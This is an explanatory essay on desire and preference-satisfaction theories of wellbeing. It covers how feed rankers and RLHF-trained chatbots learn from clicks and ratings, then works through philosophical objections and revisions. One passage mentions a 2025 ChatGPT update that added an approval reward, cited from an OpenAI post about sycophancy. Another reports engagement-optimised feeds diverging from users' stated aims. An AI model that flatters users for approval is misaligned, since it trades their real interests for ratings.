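# Preference satisfaction as a measure of wellbeing, and the risks of AI that optimises for what people say they want

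## What it means to judge a life by whether wants are met

According to one standard theory of wellbeing, preference satisfaction, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Many economists use some version of this idea, partly because choices are easier to observe than feelings. Developers of social media feeds and chatbots also treat what people choose or say as a guide to what would serve them. The systems that order feeds learn from what people click on and reply to, and chatbots learn in part from which answers people rate highly. The long-running dispute about wants and welfare therefore now bears on products that very large numbers of people use.

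### Wellbeing, desires and preferences

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers also call it welfare, and *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) uses the two words interchangeably. Health is at most a part of wellbeing, although people link the two in everyday talk. A healthy person can still be lonely or stuck in work they hate. Wellbeing can also be negative, as it is for someone in severe, unending pain.

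Wellbeing is what is good for a person, which can differ from what is morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to a development charity. The gift may be morally good and may help the people who receive it, but that doesn't settle whether it was good for the giver. Similarly, a swindler who escapes detection may be doing rather well. A theory of wellbeing therefore leaves open how anyone ought to act. Someone can believe that satisfying a spiteful wish benefits the spiteful person and still condemn the wish.

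A desire is an attitude of wanting something to be the case. A preference is a comparative desire, wanting one option more than another. Hendrycks points out in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) that a person can want a holiday without comparing it with anything, whereas a preference needs at least two alternatives. A patient may prefer one unpleasant treatment to another and want neither. Satisfying that preference gives the patient only the better of two bad options, and how much it is worth to them depends on what else was on offer.

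The word "satisfaction" also misleads because it sounds like a feeling. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) gives the standard form of the theory, in which a desire is fulfilled if and only if the thing desired comes about. A woman who wants her brother to recover from an illness has that desire fulfilled when he recovers, even if she never hears the news. Most people who hold the theory add that stronger desires count for more, whether they are fulfilled or frustrated.

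Economists usually work with preferences, because a set of comparisons can yield a ranking. Suppose a person can compare any two options on a list, and suppose the comparisons fit together, so that whenever they like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, they also like X at least as much as Z. Economists can then attach a number U to each option such that

U(X) ≥ U(Y) exactly when the person likes X at least as much as Y.

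A utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. For earlier economists, "utility" meant an amount of pleasure, and people preferred X to Y because X gave them more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how Vilfredo Pareto and later writers reversed this. Nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so they started with preferences and chose numbers to fit them. In the modern sense, a high number means only that someone ranks an option highly, whether or not they will enjoy it.

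### Three families of theory

Philosophers usually group theories of wellbeing into three types. According to hedonism, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theory, it is the satisfaction of a person's desires or preferences. According to objective list theory, some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

Hedonism, desire theory and objective list theory give much the same verdicts in ordinary cases, since most people want friends and enjoy having them, and friendship would be on anyone's list of what makes a life good. The verdicts can differ for unusual people, such as a man who has never wanted friends and is content without them. A hedonist will ask whether friendship would have brought him more pleasure than solitude does. A desire theorist will find nothing missing, because he has no unmet want. An objective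 list theorist can hold that his life lacks something good, even if he doesn't mind.

Even where the families agree about what is good for someone, they disagree about why. A hedonist and a desire theorist may both conclude that an afternoon of swimming did a person good, the hedonist because it was pleasant and the desire theorist because the person wanted it. The difference hardly matters for a single afternoon, but it matters a good deal to anyone building a system to keep producing whatever makes the afternoon good, because a system that aims at pleasure will eventually act differently from one that aims at satisfied wants.

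### Welfare itself, or a sign of it

There are two different reasons to care whether people get what they want. The first is that welfare consists of getting what one wants. The second is that people tend to want what is good for them, so their preferences are evidence of something else that matters, such as enjoyment or health. Much of the dispute over preference satisfaction depends on which reason a person has in mind, and the same statistics about what people chose can be used to support either view.

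Economists have treated preferences both as evidence of welfare and as the criterion for it. Heathwood describes how A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, took the elements of welfare to be states of consciousness. Pigou wanted something a science could measure and proposed money, since what people will pay reflects their desires, and their desires bear some relation to those states. Later welfare economists dropped the claim about consciousness but kept preferences as the measure. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that, in deciding what is good for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

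The two positions disagree about whether a person can get everything they want and still fare badly. Hendrycks gives the example of someone whom advertising manipulates into preferring junk food. If preferences are evidence of welfare, the advertising has made that evidence unreliable, and the person now wants something harmful. If welfare simply is preference satisfaction, Hendrycks argues, it makes no sense to say that people might prefer what is bad for them, and satisfying a manipulated preference is as good as satisfying any other. This argument goes slightly too far, because Heathwood distinguishes what is good in itself from what is good given all its effects. A meal that satisfies tonight's craving may frustrate many later desires, such as the desire not to feel ill, so a desire theorist can still say it is bad overall. But on the simple theory, someone whose wants were all satisfied,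 including the implanted ones, cannot have had a poor life.

The choice between the two positions determines what counts as an error when preferences are used as a measure. On the evidential view, one has to ask when choices are a reliable sign of welfare and what might make them unreliable, as one would with a thermometer hung next to a radiator. On the other view, there is no separate welfare that preferences could fail to reflect, so the only possible mistakes are about what a person prefers.

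### Stated, revealed and idealised preferences

Those mistakes are common because there is more than one way to find out what a person prefers. Hendrycks gives the example of someone who says they want to eat well, orders fast food most evenings, and would choose differently if they fully understood the drawbacks and benefits.

What this diner says is a stated preference, as are survey answers and the ratings and requests people give an AI system. One advantage of stated preferences is that people often give them when they aren't facing temptation. A known weakness is that people may report what sounds admirable, so the diner may care less about vegetables than they tell a friend or a researcher.

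The diner's order shows a revealed preference, meaning one that an observer infers from behaviour. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without reference to mental states. On the simplest version, a person counts as liking X at least as much as Y if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. They strictly prefer X if they also never choose Y when X is available. Under this crude rule, if the diner orders a burger on six nights and a salad from the same menu on the seventh, they count as indifferent between the two. To learn anything more useful, an observer has to count how often the diner makes each choice.

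Relying on choices is morally as well as practically attractive, because nobody else decides what the diner ought to want. But a choice shows how the options looked to the chooser, which may not be how they are. In another of Hendrycks's examples, someone buys a used car without knowing it is defective. The purchase does not mean they preferred a defective car. Similarly, when a smoker who is trying to quit has a cigarette, that does not show they think smoking is best.

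The diner's third preference is an idealised preference. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes such preferences as those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. In this example the idealised preference matches what the diner says, but a well-informed diner might instead decide that the health gain was small, that the burgers were a real pleasure, and that the talk of eating well had come mostly from guilt. The fully informed diner does not exist, so any claim about their preferences is an inference from what the actual diner says and does.

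Stated and revealed preferences also diverge in practice. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they curated for themselves resembled a feed built to maximise engagement less than randomly generated feeds did. So in this study, maximising engagement moved people further from what they said they wanted than chance would have. This does not show which feed was better for them, since they may have overstated their taste for serious news.

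### How AI systems learn from choices and ratings

An AI system can directly observe only expressed preferences, which people either state or reveal through their behaviour. Recommender systems, which decide what appears in a feed, rely mainly on revealed preferences. They usually use data on engagement, the measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to show the mechanism. When a user opens the For You feed, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe from the company's 2025 code, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they do not. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will engage with each one. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and the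 system mixes what remains with advertisements. In a description that accompanied a newer release of the code, X (2026) lists the actions whose probability its model predicts. They include liking, replying, reposting, clicking and lingering on a post, as well as blocking, muting or reporting its author. The system combines the predictions into one number:

Final score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

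Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The posts with the highest scores go into the feed.

The weights matter as much as the predictions. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the formula X made public in 2023 gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, and the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. If one post has a 4% chance of drawing a reply from a certain user and a 10% chance of a like, and a second post has a 1% chance of a reply and a 60% chance of a like, the 2023 weights score the first at 0.59 and the second at about 0.44, counting only those two actions. With the reply weight at 5.0 and the like weight still at 0.5, the scores become 0.25 and 0.35, so the second post now ranks higher. The order changes, even though the user has not, because the company changed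 its judgement of how much a reply should count, which data about the user's behaviour cannot settle.

The score ranks options for the feed, roughly as a utility function does for an economist. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, notes that training on such signals assumes that behaviour is a useful proxy for what people want, need or value, and argues that researchers should distinguish between behaviour, preference and value. A click is behaviour, but it takes further argument to show that it is also a preference, or a sign of anything the person cares about.

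Chat models learn more from stated preferences. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its own models. Developers start with a model that has already learned to produce text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. When the ratings come from people who compare or rank the responses, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Variants mentioned in Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) include training on preferences that other language models generate, and direct preference optimisation, which builds preferences into the model directly.

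Li also reports the view that most widely deployed AI systems rest on the assumption, sometimes unspoken, that a system aligned with human preferences will also be aligned with human values. OpenAI's account suggests that users' approval is only one of several things chatbots are trained on. Its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's written rules for model behaviour, as well as "do users like them". The company still has to decide how much weight to give that last question, as X does with replies, and an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a further reward signal for approval, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

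The diner could meet both kinds of system in one evening. A delivery app that ranks restaurants by past orders will put burgers at the top. A chatbot asked for a week of healthy meals will produce a plan full of vegetables, and may well earn a thumbs-up. Both have responded to preferences the diner expressed, but neither has any record of what the diner would choose with full information and a clear head. Whether either has done the diner any good depends on whether satisfying preferences of any of these kinds is a good measure of how well a life is going, and on what happens to people and their wants when powerful systems pursue that measure.

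## The case that getting what you want is what makes life go well

The boldest form of desire theory counts people's wants just as they are, whether or not they are informed, sensible or admirable. A diner who craves a burger is better off, as far as that craving goes, for getting one. Philosophers have proposed many counterexamples. Defenders can answer more of them than one might expect for so simple a theory, though they have had to think harder about what wanting is.

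### From Hobbes to the economists

Ancient and medieval writers mostly raised the theory to reject it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles defends a version of it against Socrates, and Augustine thought Cicero had already refuted it. Heathwood finds Thomas Hobbes more sympathetic to the theory. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a man calls good whatever he desires, and that nothing is good "simply or absolutely". Henry Sidgwick, the English utilitarian, read this as a claim about what is good for a person. His *The Methods of Ethics* may contain the first thorough discussion of the idea. Sidgwick thought it more promising to ask what a person would desire if they could perfectly foresee how things would turn out and feel, but in the end he did not accept that version either.

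The theory became influential in the twentieth century, especially among economists. John Harsanyi held that people's own wants are the ultimate criterion of what is good for them, a view he called "the important philosophical principle of preference autonomy". An economist who follows this principle does not have to judge whether opera does people more good than football. The theory also drew support from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. In 1926 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed calling the things a person ultimately desires "goods", meaning only that the person desires them.

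### Why nothing could benefit someone it leaves cold

The best-known argument for the theory comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, who held that what is good for someone must connect with what they would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive. He called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". It is hard to believe, for example, that a lifetime of opera tickets would do any good in itself for someone who will always find opera boring. Philosophers call Railton's view internalism about wellbeing, or the resonance requirement. Wanting something is the plainest way of finding it attractive, so a theory based on wants easily meets the requirement.

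However, this argument supports only part of the theory. Railton's principle gives a necessary condition for something to benefit a person, which may not be sufficient. Perhaps friendship benefits only people who care about it, while caring about lottery numbers benefits nobody. Railton also added "at least if he were rational and aware", which leaves room for correcting people's wants before counting them. *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) describes resonance as probably the theory's most prominent attraction, but allows that pleasure and happiness might meet the requirement too. Internalism counts against a list of goods that apply to people regardless of what they care about, but it does not decide between desire theory and hedonism.

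Desire theorists therefore try to show that their theory can explain what rival theories get right. Hedonists think pleasure is good for people. If an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants to be having it, then every pleasure already contains a satisfied desire. If pleasure is instead a distinctive feeling, someone could have it without caring about it, and Heathwood argues that it is then no longer clear that the feeling is good for that person. As for friendship and knowledge, virtually everyone wants them, which would explain why they look like goods for everybody.

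A believer in objective goods can reverse this last explanation. When people think about their own interests, they seem to want friends because friendship is good for them, whereas desire theory implies that wanting friendship is what makes it good for them. The dispute comes down to rare cases like the contented man who has never wanted friends. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that friendship would not benefit him as that it would. Few people have firm enough opinions about such cases to settle the dispute.

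The theory has a clearer advantage over hedonism where people are deceived. Thomas Nagel described a businessman who happily believes that his family love him and his colleagues respect him, but his wife hates him and his colleagues ridicule him behind his back. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, points out that a hedonist must call this an outstandingly good life. A desire theorist can object that the man wants love and respect and has neither. Desire theorists say much the same about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that feeds its user a perfect simulation of a delightful life. Most people want to do things and have friends, and someone in the machine only seems to. Even so, Mariqueo-Russell notes that the machine might satisfy so many other desires, especially for sensations, that its user would still be better off overall.

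Finally, the theory allows people to disagree about how to live. Lukas observes that Roger Federer's desires are mostly about tennis, while Lukas's own are more about television and beer. The same rule applies to both men, but a good life is different for each, and nobody has to rank tennis above beer. The theory does not extend this tolerance to beliefs about welfare, since it implies that someone who thinks knowledge benefits even those who don't want it is wrong.

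### Adding up a life

In its most common form the theory is a sum. Lukas builds it from three claims: every satisfied desire is good for the person who has it and every frustrated one is bad; how good or bad depends on how strong the desire is; and the value of a life, or any part of one, is the total. With W for a person's welfare,

W = Σ (strength of each satisfied desire) − Σ (strength of each frustrated desire)

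Suppose a cellist wants a place in an orchestra with strength 8, wants her sister's operation to succeed with strength 6, and wants her neighbours to stop shouting with strength 2. She gets the place and the operation succeeds, but the neighbours keep shouting, so her total is 8 + 6 − 2 = 12. If the orchestra had rejected her, her total would have been 6 − 8 − 2 = −4. Rejection would lower her total by 16, twice the strength of the desire, because it removes a gain of 8 and adds a loss of 8. If she had never cared about orchestras, her total would have been 4 whatever the orchestra decided. Under this formula, her total also rises whenever she acquires and satisfies a new want, which the philosopher Derek Parfit objected to using a case about an addictive drug.

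The numbers need some justification, because a utility function that only ranks options does not show how much more a person wants one thing than another. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, describes two ways to measure this. Economists tend to derive the strength of preferences from choices between gambles. If Angela is indifferent between apple juice for certain and a one-in-three chance of orange juice with water otherwise, then her preference for orange over apple is twice as strong as her preference for apple over water. Philosophers more often treat the strength of a desire as a basic psychological fact, which is closer to how people talk but harder to check.

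The minus term is also open to dispute. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what the bad counterpart of a satisfied desire is, and Shelly Kagan has suggested that the theory is more plausible as an account of what makes life go well than of what makes it go badly. Philosophers even disagree about which thing the plus term should count as good. If Ronnie wants to dance and does, one view is that the dancing is good for him because he wants it. Lukas holds instead that the good thing is the combination of wanting to dance and dancing. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, argues for the first view, partly because the dancing is what appeals to Ronnie. Both views can give the same total for how well his life is going.

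### The stranger on the train

People want things that seem to have nothing to do with them. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If getting what you want is what makes life go well, Parfit's life goes better at that point, which he found implausible. Lukas gives odder examples, such as wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, or wanting Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue.

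Kagan argues that a benefit to a person must change their body or mind, because a person consists of just those two things. Yet on the preference view, if someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, one extra atom in a distant galaxy could lower their welfare while leaving their body and mind unchanged. Lukas replies that welfare belongs to a life, not to a body. Someone's exact physical duplicate, alone in an otherwise empty universe, would have no children, job or house, and so would lead a very different life. A full account of a life should therefore mention whether the person's hopes came true. That seems right, but a full account would also include facts that don't affect how good the life was, such as the person's birthplace.

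Mark Overvold, a defender of desire theory, tried to exclude remote wants by counting a desire only if what is desired could be the case at a given time only if the person existed then. The stranger can recover whether or not Parfit exists, so Parfit's desire for that recovery doesn't count, and neither do desires about what happens after one's death. But the proposal also excludes the desire for one's team to win, and some people care about that as much as about anything in their own lives. Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, but this restriction is easy to get round. Lukas asks us to suppose that Parfit had instead wanted to live in a world where the stranger recovers. That desire is about Parfit's own life, yet satisfying it seems to benefit him no more than satisfying the original one.

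Another approach is to require awareness, so that the recovery benefits Parfit only if he learns of it. This fits the case well and still counts the football fan's victory as a benefit. But it also implies that a frustrated want harms people only if they know about it. The businessman's family's contempt then does him no harm, although he still misses the benefit of real love. Some versions require only that a person believe a want is satisfied. On these versions he misses nothing, and the theory loses its advantage over hedonism. L. W. Sumner, a critic of desire theory, warned that adding a requirement about experience ends up turning it into a theory of experience in which desire plays no part.

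Lukas accepts a result that others find absurd, that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit, but holds that it is only slightly good. Over a lifetime people have an enormous number of desires, most of them about their own work, families and sensations. A single mild wish about a stranger adds so little to the total that people mistake it for nothing. This explanation is reasonable for mild wishes, but Parfit's wish was strong, and Lukas has to imagine it as fairly weak for the explanation to work. Under the formula, a person who cared passionately about the number of atoms in the universe would gain or lose a great deal depending on that number.

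Barrett thinks the earlier restrictions rely on the wrong feature of desires. Besides an owner, an object and a strength, a desire has someone for whose sake the owner wants the object. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. Barrett proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that they want it for their own sake. Parfit wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery does not benefit Parfit, even if he hears about it. Parents usually want their children to flourish for both their children's sake and their own, which explains why a child's success is good for the parents as well.

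A critic will suspect that wanting something for one's own sake just means wanting it because it would be good for one, in which case the theory explains welfare in terms of welfare. Barrett replies with the example of a parent who tells a grown-up child that a life of villainy is serving the child very well, but who still wants the child to be a decent person, for the child's sake, even if that would leave the child somewhat worse off. If this parent is making sense, wanting something for someone's sake is different from wanting it because it would be good for them. The example won't persuade someone who suspects that the parent secretly thinks virtue would be better for the child. Still, Barrett's proposal handles the stranger, the football fan and the parent together, and none of the other restrictions does so without a serious drawback.

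### Counting grass and wishing harm

Other wants are about the person's own life but seem worthless. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim is to count blades of grass. If he counts them as he wishes and wants nothing else, the formula implies that his life is very good. One could reply that he would give up counting if he knew what else he could do, but that reply relies on a theory that corrects people's wants. Heathwood also doubts that knowledge would always have this effect.

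A defender of actual wants has to say that the grass-counter is doing well, which is easier to accept when separated from other judgements about his life. His talent is wasted, other people lose whatever he might have done for them, and his life is not one to admire, but none of this shows that it is bad for him. If somebody made him take up mathematics and it didn't interest him, it would be strange to call that a favour. Barrett adds that a parent who fully accepts that a grass-counting child is well off might still want a more meaningful life for the child. So people may regret such a life because they care about meaning, which they can want for someone in addition to welfare. An objective list theorist will answer that a meaningful life is one of the things that make someone well off, and Barrett's example cannot settle whether that is true.

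Malicious wants raise a different worry. If a man wants to torture kittens and does so, the theory counts this as a gain for him. As with the undetected swindler, a desire theorist can grant the gain and still condemn the act. Successful cruelty angers people partly because the cruel person has benefited from it. Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice when adding up the welfare of a whole society. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, finds it unclear whether Harsanyi thought that satisfying them was no benefit to the individual or only that society should ignore the benefit. A desire theorist can take the second view without changing the theory of welfare.

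Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* applies the same general strategy to a longer list that includes base, pointless and artificially aroused desires. It argues that each such desire is either not really defective or defective in a way the theory can accommodate, for instance because satisfying it frustrates other desires later.

### The father who gives up his life

Overvold's most influential objection concerned self-sacrifice. In his example, a father wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive college, but his only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After careful thought he kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and the sons complete their education and lead happy lives. This is plainly a sacrifice. But he chose it voluntarily and with full knowledge, so it was what he most wanted, and the want did not rest on a mistake. If the best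 outcome for a person is the one they most want when fully informed, he did what was best for himself and sacrificed nothing. The same reasoning would apply to anyone who knowingly gives something up, so self-sacrifice would be impossible.

Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that the argument applies only to desire theories that rank a person's possible lives by which one they would prefer if shown them all. The summing theory instead counts all the desires the person would have in each life, including future ones, and measures how well that life would satisfy them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the short life the father's great desire for his sons adds 50 and the distress of his last hours takes away 20, which leaves 30. In the long life he might have had, decades of ordinary satisfied wants add 400, while his disappointment about the college and his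 spells of guilt take away 150, which leaves 250. Choosing the short life is a sacrifice because he prefers it even though it is worth less to him.

A person can vividly understand how much desire satisfaction each of two lives would contain and still prefer the life with less, because what people want for the world now may not match what would satisfy them later. Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan such a choice. In one life, she would live in decadence and thoroughly enjoy it, while everyone else was miserable and she did not mind. In the other, she would toil and hate it, while everyone else flourished and she did not care. The first life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent when she makes the choice.

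This reply relies on the father having a long future to lose, so critics can test it with a smaller sacrifice. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night but helps at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. She stays all evening, so she apparently wants to be there more than at the disco and is sacrificing nothing. Heathwood answers that the comparison must use the desires she would have had at the disco, where she would have wanted to hear each song and to go on dancing with her partner. She barely has those desires at the soup kitchen, but at the disco they would have been strong and satisfied.

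Mariqueo-Russell (2023) resists the argument more directly in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, denying that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength. If that is right, Alice can act on the weaker of two desires, so choosing the soup kitchen does not show that she wanted it more, and the objection fails at its first step. But choices then become a much less reliable guide to how strongly people want things, which is awkward for anyone who adopted the theory because choices are easy to observe.

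### Wanting to be badly off

The last objection is that the theory contradicts itself. Suppose a woman who loathes herself has just one desire, to be badly off. If she is badly off, her only desire is satisfied, so she is not badly off. If she is not badly off, her only desire is frustrated, so she is badly off.

Suppose, in the formula, that her desire to be badly off has strength 5 and that "badly off" means having a total below zero. If her other desires add up to −40, the wish is satisfied, and her total of −35 makes her badly off. If they add up to +40, the wish is frustrated, and her total of 35 means she is not badly off. Both cases are consistent. A contradiction arises only when her other desires add up to at least −5 and less than 5, because then satisfying the wish would bring her total to zero or above, and frustrating it would bring the total below zero. Such cases are rare,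 but a theory of welfare should not generate contradictions about anybody.

In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow notes that the contradiction depends on certain assumptions, and proposes a version of the theory that avoids it by letting welfare depend partly on how close a desire is to being satisfied. A simplified model shows why closeness could help. Suppose the wish's contribution to her welfare rises smoothly from −5 to +5 as her life gets worse, instead of jumping between them. Some level of welfare then always makes the sum consistent. If she has no other desires and the rise is symmetrical, that level is zero, where the wish contributes nothing and she is neither well nor badly off. This change complicates the theory's formula but keeps its main idea, so the paradox is a much smaller threat than the objections about the stranger and the grass-counter.

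### Being drawn to something

Several of these cases involve an ambiguity in the word "want". Heathwood's 2019 paper uses an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who is longing for a country walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. With a sinking heart, he goes to keep the man company. In one sense he must have wanted to go, because nobody forced him, but in another sense he did not want to at all.

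Heathwood calls the first sense behavioural desire: a state that disposes a person to try to bring something about, and whose strength depends on which things the person would choose over others. The second is genuine attraction, in which the thing appeals to the person, who looks forward to it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction counts towards welfare. This keeps the formula's structure but replaces the strengths that go into it.

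The effect is clearest with small sacrifices. Suppose two friends are both secretly craving the last slice of pizza, and one of them claims to be full. The craving lasts all evening, yet this person would make the same choice again. No long future is at stake, so counting later desires does not help much. Giving up the slice was no loss if we judge what the person most wanted by their choice, but it was a loss if we judge by attraction, because the slice was what appealed to them. Even judged by attraction, someone who took real delight in a friend's enjoyment, or who would have felt awful about taking the slice, might do best by giving it away. The attraction measure therefore improves on theories that exclude every altruistic or moral desire, since people can be deeply invested in justice or in their children.

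Heathwood applies the distinction to three other cases. A smoker who is giving up gets through a month of constant cravings. In the behavioural sense, he does what he most wants at every moment, which is not to smoke, yet he has a dreadful month. Warren Quinn's imaginary "radio man" is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees, without interest or enjoyment, and he seems to gain nothing by it. Lois overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. She would give almost anything to avoid that fate, so by the standard of choice she has acquired a very strong desire and immediately satisfied it, yet an overheard remark should not make her life enormously better. On the revised theory she gains nothing, because she knows that dinosaurs are extinct and the prospect doesn't trouble her.

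Heathwood also connects the distinction with research by the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argues that "wanting" can be active without "liking" and that this helps to explain addiction, in which a person may pursue a drug they no longer much enjoy. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* Heathwood suggests that desires of the kind involved in liking should count and that Berridge's wanting is merely behavioural. The match is imperfect, because liking is most naturally a response to something one already has, whereas attraction can be to something one has never tried. Heathwood also treats the smoker's cravings as genuine attraction, although craving is where one might expect wanting and liking to separate. The 2019 paper offers a test that could sort such cases. If a person is genuinely attracted to something and believes that it is happening, they take pleasure in it, so a craving that brings no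 pleasure at all when the person knowingly gets what they craved would not be genuine attraction.

Requiring genuine attraction therefore deals well with self-sacrifice and with compulsive or indifferent pursuit. It does not help with Parfit's stranger, because Parfit's sympathy was warm and the recovery really did appeal to him, and Heathwood says that remote desires need a separate solution. It also does not exclude a man who counts grass with enthusiasm or a sadist who delights in cruelty, and someone who relishes the thought of being badly off could still generate the paradox. Adding an awareness requirement would deal with the stranger, but it would move the theory close to hedonism, since by Heathwood's test a person who is drawn to something and believes they have it is already enjoying it. Barrett's restriction to what people want for their own sake avoids that result, and a desire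 theorist can combine it with genuine attraction.

This revised theory is harder to apply than the one economists adopted. What people choose, click on or buy is evidence of behavioural desire, and a record of Gosling's afternoon with his acquaintance would look the same as a record of an afternoon he had been looking forward to. Heathwood concedes that attraction is harder to measure, but replies that ease of measurement is not evidence that a theory of welfare is true.

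## The view that only informed or corrected wants count

People often want things they know too little about. Heathwood describes someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Requiring genuine attraction doesn't exclude this desire, because the pie does appeal to him. The usual response is to correct people's wants before counting them. On this view, what is good for the man is whatever he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated the facts. If he knew what the pie would do to him, he would probably no longer want it.

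### Wants that rest on mistakes

A desire theorist can handle some mistakes with a smaller repair, which is to count only intrinsic desires, or desires for things for their own sake. Suppose a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. If the snow arrives after she has had to cancel the trip, it does her no good, and her desire is excluded because it wasn't intrinsic. Heathwood suspects that this restriction goes too far, since a father who sees straight As on his son's report card seems to benefit even if he wanted the grades only as a means to something else. The restriction also doesn't help with the pie, which the man wants to eat for its own sake.

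People who lack information can fail to want things that would benefit them, as well as want things that would harm them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. With full information, this person would want it. Sobel also describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. If she were fully informed, she would no longer want the wedding.

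### What Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt each add

The idea comes partly from John Stuart Mill, who thought some kinds of pleasure more valuable than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill appealed to the choices of "competent judges" who had experienced both kinds. In the more general form of this test that Sobel describes, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for them.

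Henry Sidgwick counts what a person would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The forecast must be emotional because someone might know that cherries give them hives and still not imagine how the hives will feel that night. Sidgwick also supposed that the person believes they could get the thing by acting, so a want does not count for less just because they have given up hope of satisfying it.

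John Rawls applied the test to whole lives. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person's good depends on "the most rational long-term plan of life", the plan they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts and on what carrying it out would be like. This deals with conflicts between wants that a person would still have when fully informed. Someone may accurately imagine both working as a ship's doctor and raising four children at home, and want both. On Rawls's version, this person's good depends on how they would fit those wants together, or which they would give up.

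Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of the later debate, describes Richard Brandt's 1979 version as measuring utility by how far a life satisfies the desires of one's ideal, fully informed self. Brandt's version adds a psychological procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. A woman who was bitten by a dog when she was four may know that most dogs are harmless and still loathe them all. Learning more facts won't change that, but dwelling on the facts she already knows, as Brandt's procedure requires, might. The procedure excludes no desire for being odd or unworthy, so even a wish to count blades of grass would be included if it survived.

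### Whether the pie needs a repair at all

Heathwood thinks the theory of actual wants can explain the pie case without correcting the man's wants. Eating the pie is plainly bad for him once all its effects are included. But the theory implies only that eating a pie he badly wants is good in itself for him, which is much easier to believe.

The summing formula gives the right overall answer. Suppose his craving for the pie has strength 5, and over the next two days his desire not to feel sick will have strength 12 and his desire to go on a planned hike will have strength 6. If he eats the pie, his total is 5 − 12 − 6 = −13. If he leaves it, his total is −5 + 12 + 6 = 13. The formula also covers Sobel's cases, because the failed marriage would frustrate years of later desires, and someone who tries pineapple and loves it will want it while eating it.

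Another advantage of this reply is that it doesn't depend on guessing how information would affect the man's appetite. Some people know exactly how ill prawns make them and still want to eat them. If the man is like that, knowing about the allergy would not remove his desire, and the informed-desire theory would have to rely on the same distinction between what is good in itself and what is good overall.

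The informed-desire theory therefore needs a better justification than the pie example. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argued that a desire theorist cannot have one. It makes sense to replace a watch's battery before reading it because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, there would be no reason to fix it. Similarly, Enoch saw no reason to improve a person's wants first if those wants determine what is good for them. People who do so seem to believe that wants can be more or less accurate about some independent fact about welfare, which a desire theorist is supposed to deny.

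Sobel answers that there is a prior fact, but it is about what the option would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has them cleanse their palate between flavours, keeps them equally hungry for each one, and varies the order. These precautions are meant to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and the tester doesn't need any view about which one ought to win. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture is in a sense for the thing as the person wrongly imagines it, rather than for the thing itself.

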